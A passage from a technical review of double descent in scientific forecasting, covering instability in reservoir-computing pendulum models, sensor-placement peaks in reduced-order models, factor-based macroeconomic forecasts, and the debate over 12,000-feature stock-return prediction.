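where f is the rate of change and Δt is the time step. These two weights add up to 1, and no other pair gives the same order of accuracy. The trained model instead learned velocity weights that almost canceled and grew rapidly with the amount of data. The table gives those for one component of the velocity, in the equation that predicts the change in that component.

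| Trajectories | Sizes of the two weights (opposite signs) | Wrong magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 and 1.5 | 23% |
| 100 | 13.9 and 14.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 109.6 and 110.0 | 100% |

A short calculation shows why a weight of 110 is dangerous. If the weights are c and about −c, they add roughly

0.01c (v(t) − v(t−1))

to the next velocity. An error in the latest change of velocity is therefore multiplied by about 0.01c at every step. With c = 14 the factor is 0.14 and the error dies out. With c = 110 the factor is 1.1, and the error grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 steps. This ignores the forces and friction, but it puts the onset of instability near c = 100, between the weights for 100 and 1,000 trajectories.

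One-step tests miss this because they supply the true previous state. The pendulum has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, but the model takes two consecutive states as input, or eight numbers. True pairs of consecutive states lie on a four-dimensional surface in that eight-dimensional space, so the training data and the one-step tests stay on it. In a free run, small errors push the model off the surface, where the training data barely constrain its predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from this surface during a free run and found that it jumped from about 10⁻⁴ to numerical infinity at exactly the amount of data where the forecasts failed.

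### Two ways to restore stability

The simplest remedy is to increase the penalty in proportion to the data. Zhang and colleagues minimized the sum of squared errors plus a fixed penalty on the weights. Each additional trajectory adds to the sum of errors but not to the penalty, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. When they multiplied the penalty by the number of trajectories, the instability at large data sizes disappeared. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ per trajectory worked best, while 10⁻⁶ per trajectory gave an unstable model for every amount of data.

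This is strong evidence that the penalty per trajectory matters more than the amount of data. The original experiments also support this. With a fixed penalty of 10⁻⁴, instability appeared at about 10 trajectories, or a penalty of 10⁻⁵ per trajectory. With a fixed penalty of 0.01, the model was stable at 10⁻⁴ per trajectory and unstable at 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error in unpenalized weights, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of trajectories. Its constant depends on the data matrix, which changes with every added trajectory, so the bound alone does not prove that the weights keep growing.

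Their other remedy is to add small random noise to the training inputs while leaving the targets exact. The noise makes the current and previous states less alike and trains the model to return to the surface of true trajectories after a small error. A single noise level can work for any amount of data, but it needs careful tuning. Noise of up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ in either direction was too weak, 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest error with large amounts of data, and stronger noise quickly made predictions worse.

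Removing the delayed state also prevented the instability, but the model then fitted the flow map poorly unless the time steps were unrealistically short. Using an older state in place of the previous one reduced the redundancy but required more training data.

### How this differs from double descent

In sample-wise double descent, more data also raise test error, but only near the interpolation threshold. The pendulum model does not cross that threshold, because it has 21 coefficients per output and a single trajectory already supplies 3,000 observations. Each additional trajectory moves it further from the threshold.

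There is also no noise for the model to fit, and the one-step error on new states falls throughout. Only the free-run error rises, and it goes to infinity instead of reaching a finite peak. Zhang and colleagues looked for a second descent, but adding still more data never made the model stable again.

Both problems involve small singular values, but the values are small for different reasons. At the interpolation threshold, the smallest singular value falls by chance and rises again as rows are added. In the pendulum data, the redundancy comes from fast sampling and persists however many rows there are. Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible connection because ridge penalties help with both problems. They leave a search for double descent with more features or larger reservoirs to future work.

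### Varying the number of features

Cestnik and Martens (2025), in *Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference*, varied the number of features, using 100,000 time steps of training data. They scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and built each new feature from two earlier ones, pᵢ and pⱼ, as (1 − pᵢ) raised to the power pⱼ. This allows any number of features, whatever the number of inputs. Without noise, one-step error fell up to about 200 features and then rose sharply.

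This rise occurs at about 200 features, when there were still 500 observations per feature. It looks like the start of a double-descent peak, but that peak would be expected where the number of features is close to the number of observations. Cestnik and Martens attribute the rise to overfitting and numerical instability. Their formula for the weights inverts the product of the feature matrix and its transpose, which squares the condition number. A condition number of 10⁸ becomes 10¹⁶, about the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Repeating the experiment with a pseudoinverse computed directly from the feature matrix would help separate rounding error from overfitting.

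Adding 1 percent measurement noise prevented the rise and kept training and validation errors close. With that noise, free-running models with 1,000 features also reproduced the long-term behavior of two standard chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler equations. This is consistent with the pendulum results, although Cestnik and Martens did not study stability systematically. They report no second fall in error.

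In the newest comparison of reservoir sizes, *Online training of Echo State Networks to predict chaotic dynamical systems*, Provata, Syroukis and Hizanidis (2026) trained reservoirs of 100 to 1,000 nodes on 10,000 or 30,000 points from the Lorenz equations, the Rössler equations, and the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which describe a regular oscillation. One-step test error was generally lowest for sparse random networks with slightly more links than the minimum needed to connect most of the nodes. The results were qualitatively similar for both amounts of data.

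The experiment could not have shown a second fall in test error, because even the largest reservoir had ten training points per node. Provata and colleagues also corrected the readout a little after each observation instead of solving for it exactly, and they used smaller corrections for larger reservoirs. The differences they found between sizes therefore partly reflect how far each readout had trained. A better test would vary the number of nodes from well below to well above the number of training steps, use the minimum-norm readout, and report one-step and free-run errors separately.

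### Accurate forecasts that later fail

Such a test would also need long free runs. Martinuzzi trained reservoirs of 300 nodes on 7,000 points from each of 91 chaotic systems and let them run freely for 2,500 steps. Even a good model of a chaotic system soon departs from the true path, so he compared the correlation dimension of the true and predicted trajectories rather than their individual points. Correlation dimension measures how fully a trajectory fills the space around it. Differences above about 1.6 meant the forecast had failed completely.

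In one example, a reservoir with its nodes connected in a line had an error of 0.14 over the first 900 steps with a penalty of 10⁻¹², the value selected in validation. Raising the penalty to 10⁻¹¹ reduced that error to 0.09, but the error over all 2,500 steps was 2.01. Choosing the penalty by the error over the first 900 steps would therefore have given the wrong setting. With a penalty of 10⁻¹⁴, the forecast failed within 50 steps, so a penalty that is too weak or too strong can ruin a free run.

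Drawing the connections at random adds further uncertainty. Martinuzzi ran each type of reservoir 20 times per system, from different initial conditions. The median standard deviation of the error was 0.43 for random reservoirs and between 0.12 and 0.27 for ten designs with fixed connection patterns. A curve of free-run error against reservoir size based on only one random reservoir at each size could easily show a false peak.

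## Reduced-order models of physical systems

A simulation of an ocean or a flame may track temperature or velocity at tens of thousands of grid points. A reduced-order model describes the same field with far fewer numbers. Values at different points tend to vary together, so a weighted sum of a few fixed spatial patterns, called modes, can approximate most states of the field.

Engineers usually obtain the modes from past states, or snapshots, by proper orthogonal decomposition, a form of principal component analysis. Let Ψ be a table with one row per grid point and one column per mode. The field is then approximately Ψa, where a lists the weights of the modes. Manohar, Brunton and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction*, estimate these weights from a few sensors, each of which measures the field at one point. If Θ contains the rows of Ψ at those points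 and y contains the readings, the estimate is

â = Θ⁺y,

and Ψâ fills in the rest of the field. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with a new fit for every snapshot. Each sensor supplies one observation and each mode is a feature, so the interpolation threshold is where the numbers of sensors and modes are equal.

Empirical interpolation uses the same calculation inside a simulation. When a nonlinear term takes too long to compute at every grid point, the model computes it at a few points and fills in the rest with modes. Early versions used exactly as many points as modes, which puts the model at the threshold, because Θ is then square and normally has an inverse.

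Engineers plotted the peak before they called it double descent. In *Multi-fidelity sensor selection*, Clark, Brunton and Kutz (2020) plotted reconstruction error for images of faces and marked the points with equal numbers of sensors and modes. Karnik, Bhangale and colleagues (2025) identified the peak as double descent in *PySensors 2.0*, which describes a software package for placing sensors. The most detailed study is the July 2026 paper by Klishin and colleagues.

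### A two-mode example

Suppose a field has two modes with true weights of 2 and 0.5. The modes have the values (1, 0) at sensor A, (1, 0.1) at B and (0, 1) at C, so the two modes alone would give readings of 2, 2.05 and 0.5. A third pattern, which the model omits, adds 0.2 at B, so the actual reading there is 2.25. The table gives the estimated weights and their distance from the true weights.

| Sensors | Estimated weights | Error |
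|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 2, 2.5 | 2.00 |
| A and B, with a penalty | 2.11, 0.08 | 0.43 |
| B and C | 2.2, 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 2.10, 0.51 | 0.10 |

Using B along with A quadruples the error, because their rows are nearly parallel and an exact fit divides the unmodeled part of the reading, 0.2, by the difference between the rows, 0.1. Adding C fixes this because C responds strongly to the second mode. The penalty is set for weights of typical size 2 and 0.5 and reading errors of about 0.2. It shrinks the second weight more because that weight is usually smaller.

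### Sea-surface temperature

Klishin and colleagues used 1,727 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1990 to the start of 2023, each with 44,219 ocean grid points. They took 100 modes from a random 80 percent of the maps and reconstructed the temperatures from up to 200 sensors. They varied four settings with two options each, which gave 16 combinations. The sensors were placed either randomly or by an algorithm, and measured either the full field or only the part that the 100 modes can represent. The readings had either no noise or noise of about 1°C, and the estimate used either the pseudoinverse or a ridge-like penalty.

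None of the eight combinations with the penalty had a peak in error, but six of the eight without it did. The other two had neither noise nor omitted patterns, and their reconstructions were exact once there were 100 sensors. With well-placed sensors and no penalty, the error spiked near 100 sensors to about ten times the standard deviation of the data, or 19°C. With randomly placed sensors, the error first spiked at 24 sensors, and at 100 it was more than 100 times the standard deviation.

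The errors on the training maps and the held-out maps were almost identical, so the peak does not come from fitting the training maps too closely. At the threshold, the model exactly fits the readings at the sensors, and the large errors appear at the other grid points. The comparison is a weak test of how well the modes would work in later years, because the split was random and most held-out maps are only a week from a training map.

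The horizontal axis is the number of sensors, with the number of modes fixed at 100, so the pattern is closest to sample-wise double descent. The second fall comes from adding measurements, so it is not evidence that a model with more modes would do better. It also does not come from enlarging the training set, which affects the reconstruction only by determining the modes and the typical sizes of their weights.

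Clark and colleagues also varied the number of modes while keeping the number of sensors fixed. For randomized modes, the error was lowest when there were fewer modes than sensors, which is the classical side of the threshold.

The temperature experiment also reconstructs each week separately, without modeling any dynamics. Manohar and colleagues point out that in linear control systems, a model of the dynamics and a history of readings can recover the full state from a few sensors, sometimes only one. The threshold at 100 sensors therefore applies only to methods that don't use earlier readings.

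### Four parts of the error

Klishin and colleagues explain the peak as an unmodeled signal that enters an unstable inversion. Let R be the matrix that converts readings into estimated weights, which is Θ⁺ when there is no penalty. Let D be a diagonal matrix of the typical sizes of the modeled weights, and D′ the same for the omitted modes. Let Θ′ contain the values of the omitted modes at the sensors, and let η be the standard deviation of the noise. The expected squared error, summed over the grid, is

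‖D′‖² + ‖(RΘ − I)D‖² + ‖RΘ′D′‖² + η²‖R‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

| Term | Source of error | Effect of adding sensors without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ‖D′‖² | Patterns missing from the model | None |
| ‖(RΘ − I)D‖² | Weights that the sensors cannot determine | Falls to zero at the threshold |
| ‖RΘ′D′‖² | Omitted patterns mistaken for modeled ones | Peaks near the threshold |
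| η²‖R‖² | Noise mistaken for modeled patterns | Peaks near the threshold |

A peak requires a large R, and also noise or omitted patterns for R to magnify. In the two-mode example, ‖R‖² is 201 for sensors A and B but 2.01 for B and C, so the same noise would add 100 times as much squared error with A and B. The term for omitted patterns is the aliasing described earlier.

The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the measured average error in all 16 combinations, including the height of the peaks. Computing it took about 3 seconds, compared with 50 minutes for reconstructing the maps. On the training maps, the match follows almost directly from the algebra, because the typical sizes in D and D′ come from those same maps. The formula is more useful for showing which part of the error causes a peak, and an engineer can use it to compare sets of sensors quickly.

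### Placing the sensors

When there are fewer sensors than modes, R is large if the matrix ΘΘᵀ has an eigenvalue close to zero. The matrix's diagonal entries measure how strongly each sensor responds to the modes. For sensors A and B these entries are 1 and 1.01, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0.005, so the small eigenvalue comes from the combination of sensors and not from a weak response by either one. Klishin and colleagues compared the diagonal entries with the eigenvalues in this way to diagnose their sensor sets.

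In the random set, the 24th sensor was a problem on its own. It was at a location where the 100 modes have almost no effect, and it introduced an eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁸. Adding it made the error jump with 1°C of noise but not without noise, apparently because the omitted patterns were also weak at that location. Another method chose the locations where temperature varies most and ignored correlations between them. It placed the sensors in tight clusters, and they worked poorly in combination from the start.

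Better algorithms choose sensors that respond strongly but differently from one another. Manohar and colleagues use one based on a matrix method called QR factorization. It first picks the point with the longest row of mode values, treating each row as a vector. It then subtracts from every other row the part parallel to the chosen row, picks the point with the longest remainder, and repeats. In the example, it picks B and then C.

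Good sensor placement delays the instability but cannot prevent it. At most 100 rows of 100 numbers can be perpendicular to one another, and rows from real data are never all exactly perpendicular. The smallest eigenvalue therefore still dips near 100 sensors, as it does for random rows, and rises again as more sensors are added.

### Penalties, extra sensors and fewer sensors

The penalty that removed the peak depends on the noise and on the typical size of each weight. Klishin and colleagues also multiplied this penalty by a range of factors. Weaker penalties brought back a peak near 100 sensors, and stronger ones gave smooth curves with higher error. The penalty had to be roughly the right strength, but its exact value mattered less.

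An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Data-Induced Interactions of Sparse Sensors* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2023), also used a penalty, but the error still peaked when the number of sensors was about equal to the number of modes in the model. This was 100 for the temperature maps and for images of faces, and 40 for simulated flow past a cylinder. The difference from the 2026 result is probably due to the penalty's strength. In the 2023 derivation, the typical sizes of the weights come from the singular values of the whole data matrix, which grow with the number of maps. With 1,381 training maps, that makes the penalty about 1,400 times weaker than the 2026 version. A peak found "with regularization" in one study therefore doesn't contradict the absence of a peak in another.

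Adding sensors or evaluation points also helps. Peherstorfer, Drmač and Gugercin (2018), in *Stability of discrete empirical interpolation and gappy proper orthogonal decomposition*, studied empirical interpolation with noisy evaluations. With r modes, r points and noise of standard deviation σ, they proved that the expected error is at most

(best possible error with r modes + σ√r) / (smallest singular value of Θ).

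In their experiments, the error did grow roughly as √r. They increased points and modes together, so the curves follow the threshold without crossing it and could not show a second fall in error.

Using twice as many points as modes stopped this error growth in velocity reconstructions for a simulated combustion chamber. But in a model of diffusion and chemical reaction, one placement method still let the error grow as √r, even with eight points per mode, while a method designed to raise the smallest singular value kept it stable. Extra points therefore help only if they add information in directions that the existing points cover poorly.

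A penalty requires no extra measurements, but it needs estimates of the noise and of how much each weight usually varies, and some ways of finding modes do not provide the second estimate. Oversampling needs neither estimate, but it requires more sensors or more computation. Karnik and colleagues made the penalized estimate the default in their software and recommend plotting the error for different numbers of sensors and modes before installing sensors.

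When neither remedy is available, using fewer sensors can help. Without a penalty, the temperature error had a local minimum at about 80 sensors, before the peak at 100. In the two-mode example, too, A alone gives a better estimate than A and B together.

### Simulating a nonlinear wave

Klishin and colleagues then tested empirical interpolation inside a simulation of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation,

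∂ψ/∂t = (i/2) ∂²ψ/∂x² + i|ψ|²ψ,

where ψ is a complex-valued wave. Starting from 2/cosh x, the wave pulsates with a period of π/2. They simulated six periods on a grid of 256 points and took one set of modes from the wave and another from the nonlinear term. At each time step, the reduced model evaluates the nonlinear term at a few points, reconstructs the rest, and advances the weights of the wave's modes.

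Such a model has three sizes, which engineers often set equal: the number of modes for the wave, the number of modes for the nonlinear term, and the number of evaluation points. Klishin and colleagues varied them separately. The threshold lies where the number of modes for the nonlinear term equals the number of evaluation points, regardless of the number of modes for the wave.

Klishin and colleagues first reconstructed the nonlinear term from its exact values, without running the reduced model forward. With well-placed points and no penalty, the error had no peak with three nonlinear modes and peaked at six points with six modes. With nine modes, it declined slowly until about 15 points. Randomly placed points mostly fell outside the central region where the wave is, and the error was typically as large as the nonlinear term. They therefore ran the simulations only with well-placed points.

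Some simulations diverged when the number of points was close to the number of nonlinear modes, but only in models with more than three modes for the wave. With six nonlinear modes, runs diverged much earlier with the pseudoinverse than with the penalty. The simulations became stable again with more points, unlike the pendulum forecasts in reservoir computing, which never recovered as data were added.

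The error at the final time shows double descent much less clearly than the static error does. For three nonlinear modes, it declined slowly and unevenly as the number of points grew. For six and nine, it leveled off at large numbers of points, and the penalized version leveled off with fewer. The curves for three and six nonlinear modes have gaps where a peak would be expected, because the diverged runs have no final error to plot. Counting a diverged run as a very large error would produce something like a peak. However, with three nonlinear modes, runs also diverged near three points, where the static error has no peak, so the static error does not explain every failure.

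Using fewer points than nonlinear modes does not work in the simulation, because it leaves a larger error in the nonlinear term and that error enters the wave again at every step. If the reconstructed term is always off by ε, the accumulated error over the simulated time of 3π is at most about 9.4ε if existing errors do not grow, but it can reach about 990ε if they double in every unit of time. Klishin and colleagues recommend fewer sensors combined with a penalty for reduced-order models in general in their introduction, but in their discussion they rule out undersampling for this simulation and recommend a tuned penalty or extra points.

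The simulation is also an easy test in one respect, because the modes come from the same six periods that the reduced model has to reproduce. A wave with a different starting shape could contain more of the patterns that the model omits. By the error formula, this would raise any peak in the static error, but the experiment doesn't show how it would affect a free-running simulation.

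## Economic and financial forecasting

Economists also use principal components to summarize many series that move together in terms of a few common patterns, called factors. A standard monthly forecast regresses a target such as inflation on its previous value and a few factors from a hundred or more other series. The regression therefore has far fewer coefficients than months of data. Carriero and colleagues studied what happens when the number of coefficients passes the interpolation threshold.

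The data came from FRED-MD, a public collection of US monthly series, and covered January 1959 to September 2025, with 399 months for training and 399 for testing. The four targets were consumer price inflation, real personal income, industrial production and the unemployment rate. Each model started with the target's previous value and then added the principal components of the other 122 series one at a time, strongest first.

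That sweep ends at 123 coefficients, less than a third of the way to the threshold at 399. To go further, Carriero and colleagues added synthetic copies of the data as extra columns. Each copy keeps the factors' estimated contribution to every series and replaces the rest with fresh random noise. Each copy also adds 122 coefficients, so the third copy takes the model past the threshold, from 367 coefficients to 489. For all four targets, test error rose sharply near the threshold and then fell.

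The threshold lies between two and three copies, so the peak and the second fall both come from synthetic columns, which contain no information beyond the factors already in the model. The curve is good evidence of how least squares behaves when a forecaster adds noisy copies of known factors, but not of how it would behave with several hundred more real series. The target and the other series also have the same date in the equation for this exercise, so the errors may not be true forecast errors.

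In a quarterly version with about 240 series and only 132 training quarters, test error also peaked at the threshold and then fell. That is enough series for the real data to cross the threshold in principle, but 132 quarters yield at most 132 principal components. If the components were computed from the training quarters, as the paper's notation implies, there are no more real ones beyond about the threshold, and the fall again depends on the copies.

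### Why many copies act like a ridge penalty

Past the threshold, a minimum-norm forecast depends on the features only through the inner products between months. Suppose one factor drives 100 series, each with a loading of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.64. If the factor is 1 in one month and 2 in another, each synthetic copy adds an average of 100 × 0.36 × 1 × 2 = 72 to their inner product, because noise from different months averages out. The first month's inner product with itself also includes the noise variance, so each copy adds an average of 36 + 64 = 100 to it.

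With many copies, the noise therefore acts like the flat tail in benign overfitting, and the table of inner products approaches a multiple of K + ψI. Here K contains the factor part, and ψ is the total noise variance of the series, 64 in the example. If k contains the factor-based inner products between the new month and the training months, the forecast approaches

kᵀ(K + ψI)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression with penalty ψ, where the kernel is the function that compares two months. Since K has no more independent directions than there are factors, the infinitely large model is a ridge regression on those factors. With 120 months of data, the penalty shrinks the coefficient in the example by 1.5 percent. If the squared loadings summed to 2 instead of 36, it would shrink the coefficient by 21 percent, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients of weak factors the most.

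Carriero and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting works because it constructs a good kernel, "not because overparameterization is intrinsically desirable". Their proof supports this, since a forecaster can compute the limit directly without creating any copies. Their description of the kernel as pooling months with similar economic conditions is only partly accurate, because an inner product also grows with the size of the factors. The forecast is still linear in the current factors, as in the standard model, and differs mainly in its shrinkage.

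### Rolling forecasts

Carriero and colleagues then compared the limiting kernel model with the standard factor model, which uses the same factors without a penalty. They refitted both models every month on the latest 120 months, or every quarter on the latest 40 quarters, and collected about 56 years of forecasts.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Targets with lower error | Share of these that are significant at 5% |
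|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 month | 92% | 34% |
| Monthly | 6 months | 99% | 54% |
| Monthly | 12 months | 99% | 50% |
| Quarterly | 1 quarter | 96% | 9% |
| Quarterly | 8 quarters | 96% | 30% |

The gains are small. For forecasts one step ahead, the root mean squared error fell by an average of 1 percent in the monthly data and 5 percent in the quarterly data. The targets also share the same recessions and recoveries, so far fewer than a hundred of the more than one hundred wins can be counted as independent results.

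The paper presents the quarterly gains as evidence about interpolation because the data have more series (240) than quarters (40). However, the model tested is a ridge regression on at most 20 factors, which never comes close to fitting the data exactly. The comparison is good evidence that shrinking factor coefficients helps. The larger quarterly gain may simply reflect how poorly unpenalized least squares estimates up to 21 coefficients from 40 observations.

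### Benign overfitting with dependent data

Factor-driven data have a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, which is roughly what benign overfitting requires. Carriero and colleagues prove that such data meet two of the three conditions automatically. The third condition is that TC/(N − k) approaches zero, where T is the number of observations, N is the number of series, k is the number of factors, and C measures how unequal the tail eigenvalues are and is at least 1. With 399 months, 122 series and, say, 8 factors, the ratio is at least 3.5. Carriero and colleagues accept that existing datasets are too small, so they turned to synthetic copies.

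Nakakita and Imaizumi extended the conditions to dependent data with an argument that works only for exact fits. For any invertible matrix A, the equations Xb = y and AXb = Ay have the same solutions, and hence the same minimum-norm solution. When all the regressors have the same correlation over time, A can be chosen so that the rows of AX are independent draws, and the theory for independent data applies.

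A also transforms the noise. If each regressor keeps a fraction φ of its value from one month to the next and the noise is uncorrelated over time, A can multiply the noise variance by up to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). This upper limit is 3 for φ = 0.5, 19 for φ = 0.9 and 199 for φ = 0.99. If the noise has the same correlation over time as the regressors, A removes that correlation too, and there is no penalty for dependence.

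When regressors differ in persistence, no single A works for all of them. Nakakita and Imaizumi therefore require the temporal covariance matrix of every principal direction to stay within a fixed factor of a common reference matrix, a condition Carriero and colleagues call coherence. It excludes data in which some directions are close to random walks while others are close to white noise. Economists usually difference persistent macroeconomic series, which helps to meet the condition. It is harder to meet with predictors of stock returns, because the dividend-price ratio changes very slowly while last month's return is almost pure noise.

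The theory also describes error on an observation independent of the training data, which is more like a month in the distant future than the next month. As with ARX models, the theory does not cover regressions on the target's own past values, such as those of Carriero and colleagues.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

The sharpest dispute about overparameterized forecasting concerns the US stock market. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. Its largest model computes 12,000 random Fourier features from 15 predictors, including valuation ratios, interest rates and last month's market return. The researchers fit the model to only 12 months of returns, predict the next month, then move forward a month and repeat, through decades of data.

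Each forecast sets the size of an investment in the market for the following month, so the main results measure trading performance instead of squared error. Alpha is the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, and the information ratio is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained returns. Without a ridge penalty, the largest model had an annual information ratio of 0.296 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.8 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant). Malamud and colleagues reported that performance rose with the number of features per month, and called this the virtue of complexity.

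The result is surprising because most of the predictors barely change within a year. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model did not learn how to predict returns from these predictors.

### From random features to momentum

With more features than months, the minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. As the number of random Fourier features grows, the inner product of two months' features approaches

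exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between their 15 predictors. This similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 1.5. Among only 12 months, the most similar are usually the most recent, so recent returns get the largest weights. When the predictors become more volatile, the distances grow and all the weights shrink.

The model thus invests more after the market has risen, as a momentum strategy does, and less when the predictors are volatile. The exact formula does not hold when features are rescaled within each window, as they were in the original study, so Nagel added an empirical adjustment. The adjusted weight on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with the weight in the full model.

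He then tested a rule with no regression at all. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. The rule had a higher information ratio than the 12,000 features. After he accounted for the rule's returns as well as the market's, the model's information ratio fell from 0.255 to 0.100, with a t-statistic of 0.9. (The starting value is below 0.296 because Nagel did not rescale returns by their past volatility, which can create slight artificial predictability.)

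Nagel tested whether the model learns in two experiments with altered data. In the first, he added a simulated component to returns so that rises tended to precede falls. In the second, he kept the real returns but rebuilt each predictor after randomly flipping the signs of its monthly shocks. Flipping the signs preserves the predictor's persistence and changing volatility but destroys most of its information about the direction of returns.

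| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with flipped shocks | 0.228 | 0.388 |

The second experiment is very strong evidence, because the model lost only about a tenth of its performance when it lost most of its information. The unchanged weights in the first experiment do not alone prove a failure to learn, because in any linear regression the weights on past returns depend on the predictors and not on those returns. With decades of data, the same method could find earlier months with similar conditions and average the returns that followed. Twelve months contain too few such cases to reveal even a strong reversal, and Nagel accepts that complex models may do better with longer samples.

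The account also explains why Malamud and colleagues' strategy reduced its investments before recessions. Predictor volatility tends to rise at those times, which leads Nagel's simple rule to reduce its investments too. Malamud and colleagues had interpreted this behavior as something their strategy had learned.

### The reply to the critics

Kelly and Malamud answered several critics in 2025. They ran their own placebo test, using artificial predictors that were as persistent as the originals but had constant volatility, and the model no longer performed well. Nagel replied that constant volatility removes the volatility timing on which the strategy depends. The two placebo tests suggest that the model performs well only when the predictors' volatility changes. That volatility may contain real information about future returns, as Kelly and Malamud suggest, but the model uses it because of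 the shape of its kernel, not because it learned to do so from 12 returns.

They also objected that Nagel constructed his rule after seeing their results. This matters for whether an investor would have known the rule in advance, but it has little bearing on how the model produces its forecasts, since Nagel derives the weights from the algebra.

Another critic, Buncic, found that the benefit of more features disappears if one averages the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is a large model. This is a good answer, because a thousand models with 12 random features each use 12,000 features in total. The number of features in each model is therefore a poor measure of complexity.

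Kelly and Malamud's answer on the missing intercept is weaker. They defended leaving it out of the original regressions by noting that the average monthly return is only 0.007. However, the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the average on that scale is 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

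### Double descent without a signal

Guo and colleagues added the intercept and plotted squared error for 2 to 12,000 features, with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. For each window, test error spiked where the number of features equaled the number of months and then fell. But the error was lower at every model size with a ridge penalty so strong that the forecast was almost exactly the average return in the window.

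The risk formulas for independent features of equal variance give this pattern even when the true coefficients are all zero. In that case, with γ features per observation, the error above the threshold is σ²γ/(γ − 1), which is 11σ² at γ = 1.1, 2σ² at γ = 2 and 1.001σ² at γ = 1,000. The error falls because the model's forecasts approach the average return as it grows, so a falling error curve is not evidence that the additional features help predict returns.

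With 12,000 features, a 12-month window and no penalty, the model's squared error from 1931 to 2020 was about 1 percent higher than that of the historical average. The strategy's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.2, which fell to 1.5 after Guo and colleagues accounted for a strategy based on the historical average. They also matched returns with randomly chosen blocks of predictors from other periods, which gave an average Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) of 0.43, the same as that of the original model with a tuned penalty.

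One test examined why the original model worked without an intercept by removing the average from each feature but not from the returns. The unpenalized model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Features that hardly vary within 12 months can act as an intercept, and subtracting their averages prevents this. The test deliberately disables the model, so it identifies where the performance came from but is not a fair comparison of forecasting methods.

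Some of the evidence against a signal is less convincing. Cross-validation chose the strongest available penalty in 48 percent of months, but it based each choice on the error in a single held-out month. In the original version without an intercept or penalty, the alpha still had a t-statistic of 1.9 after accounting for the historical average. With 120-month windows and a weak penalty, the alpha was significant at the 5 percent level even with an intercept, but not when cross-validation set the penalty.

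### The limits of one history

The t-statistic of an alpha is roughly the annual information ratio times the square root of the number of years. Nagel's information ratio of 0.255 over 90 years gives a t-statistic of 2.4, as he found. Even if the effect were perfectly stable, the expected t-statistic for the 46 years from 1975 to 2020 would be only 1.7. The lack of a significant alpha after 1975 is therefore weak evidence that the effect disappeared, although almost all the gains in Nagel's cumulative returns came before the 1970s.

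The remaining difference between the large model and Nagel's simple rule is even harder to measure. At an information ratio of 0.100, it would take about 400 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2. Averaging over 1,000 random draws of the features does not help, because every draw uses the same history of returns. The error spike at the threshold is large enough to detect in historical data, but these data cannot establish whether thousands of features add a small advantage over a simple average. Trying many penalties and window lengths also makes a false success more likely.

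Researchers can use altered data to test a proposed mechanism without waiting for more market history. Nagel's experiments do this for 12-month windows, but they cannot show which patterns the real market will follow next.

### Online regression when relationships change

Long samples may also include outdated relationships between predictors and returns, while short ones are noisy. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) therefore compares training windows from one month to the full history.

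Changing the window length also changes how close the model is to the interpolation threshold. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows Malamud and colleagues' procedure with 600 features and a 12-month window, or 50 features per month. A 120-month window would give 5 features per month, and a 600-month window would give one, which is the threshold. If error rises as the window grows, the older data may reflect a different relationship, or the feature matrix may be closer to singular. Tuning the penalty at each window length, or keeping the number of features per month fixed, would help separate these two causes.

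Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026), in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, update such a model with recursive least squares, which adjusts the previous fit when an observation arrives instead of solving the whole problem again. The usual formulas accumulate rounding errors, especially when there are more features than observations. Their version updates a QR factorization of the feature matrix, which is more stable, and computes the minimum-norm solution from it. With N observations in the window and D features, the work per update grows as ND instead of D². For 100 observations and 2,000 features, ND is 200,000 and D² is 4 million.

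The paper describes double descent as the number of random Fourier features grows, so the pattern is model-wise even though the method updates over time. It reports the same pattern in experiments on simulated nonlinear series. On exchange rates and electricity demand, the method was about as accurate as standard kernel methods and 20 to 40 percent faster, so these results are not evidence that a larger model forecasts better.

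Their method also includes a forgetting factor, which gives older observations less weight. Below the threshold, this makes the fit follow recent data more closely. Above it, the weights have no effect on an exact minimum-norm fit, because multiplying an equation by a positive number does not change its solutions. Nakakita and Imaizumi could recombine the rows for the same reason. The only way to reduce an old observation's influence on such a fit is to remove it from the window.

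## Deep networks for time-series forecasting

For a linear forecaster with random features, the interpolation threshold is easy to find. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye calculated it in advance and included a model of that size in their tests. Test error peaked close to the threshold. There is no similarly simple rule for finding the threshold in deep forecasting networks, and the best-known report of double descent in these networks varied training time instead of model size.

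### Training a hundred times longer

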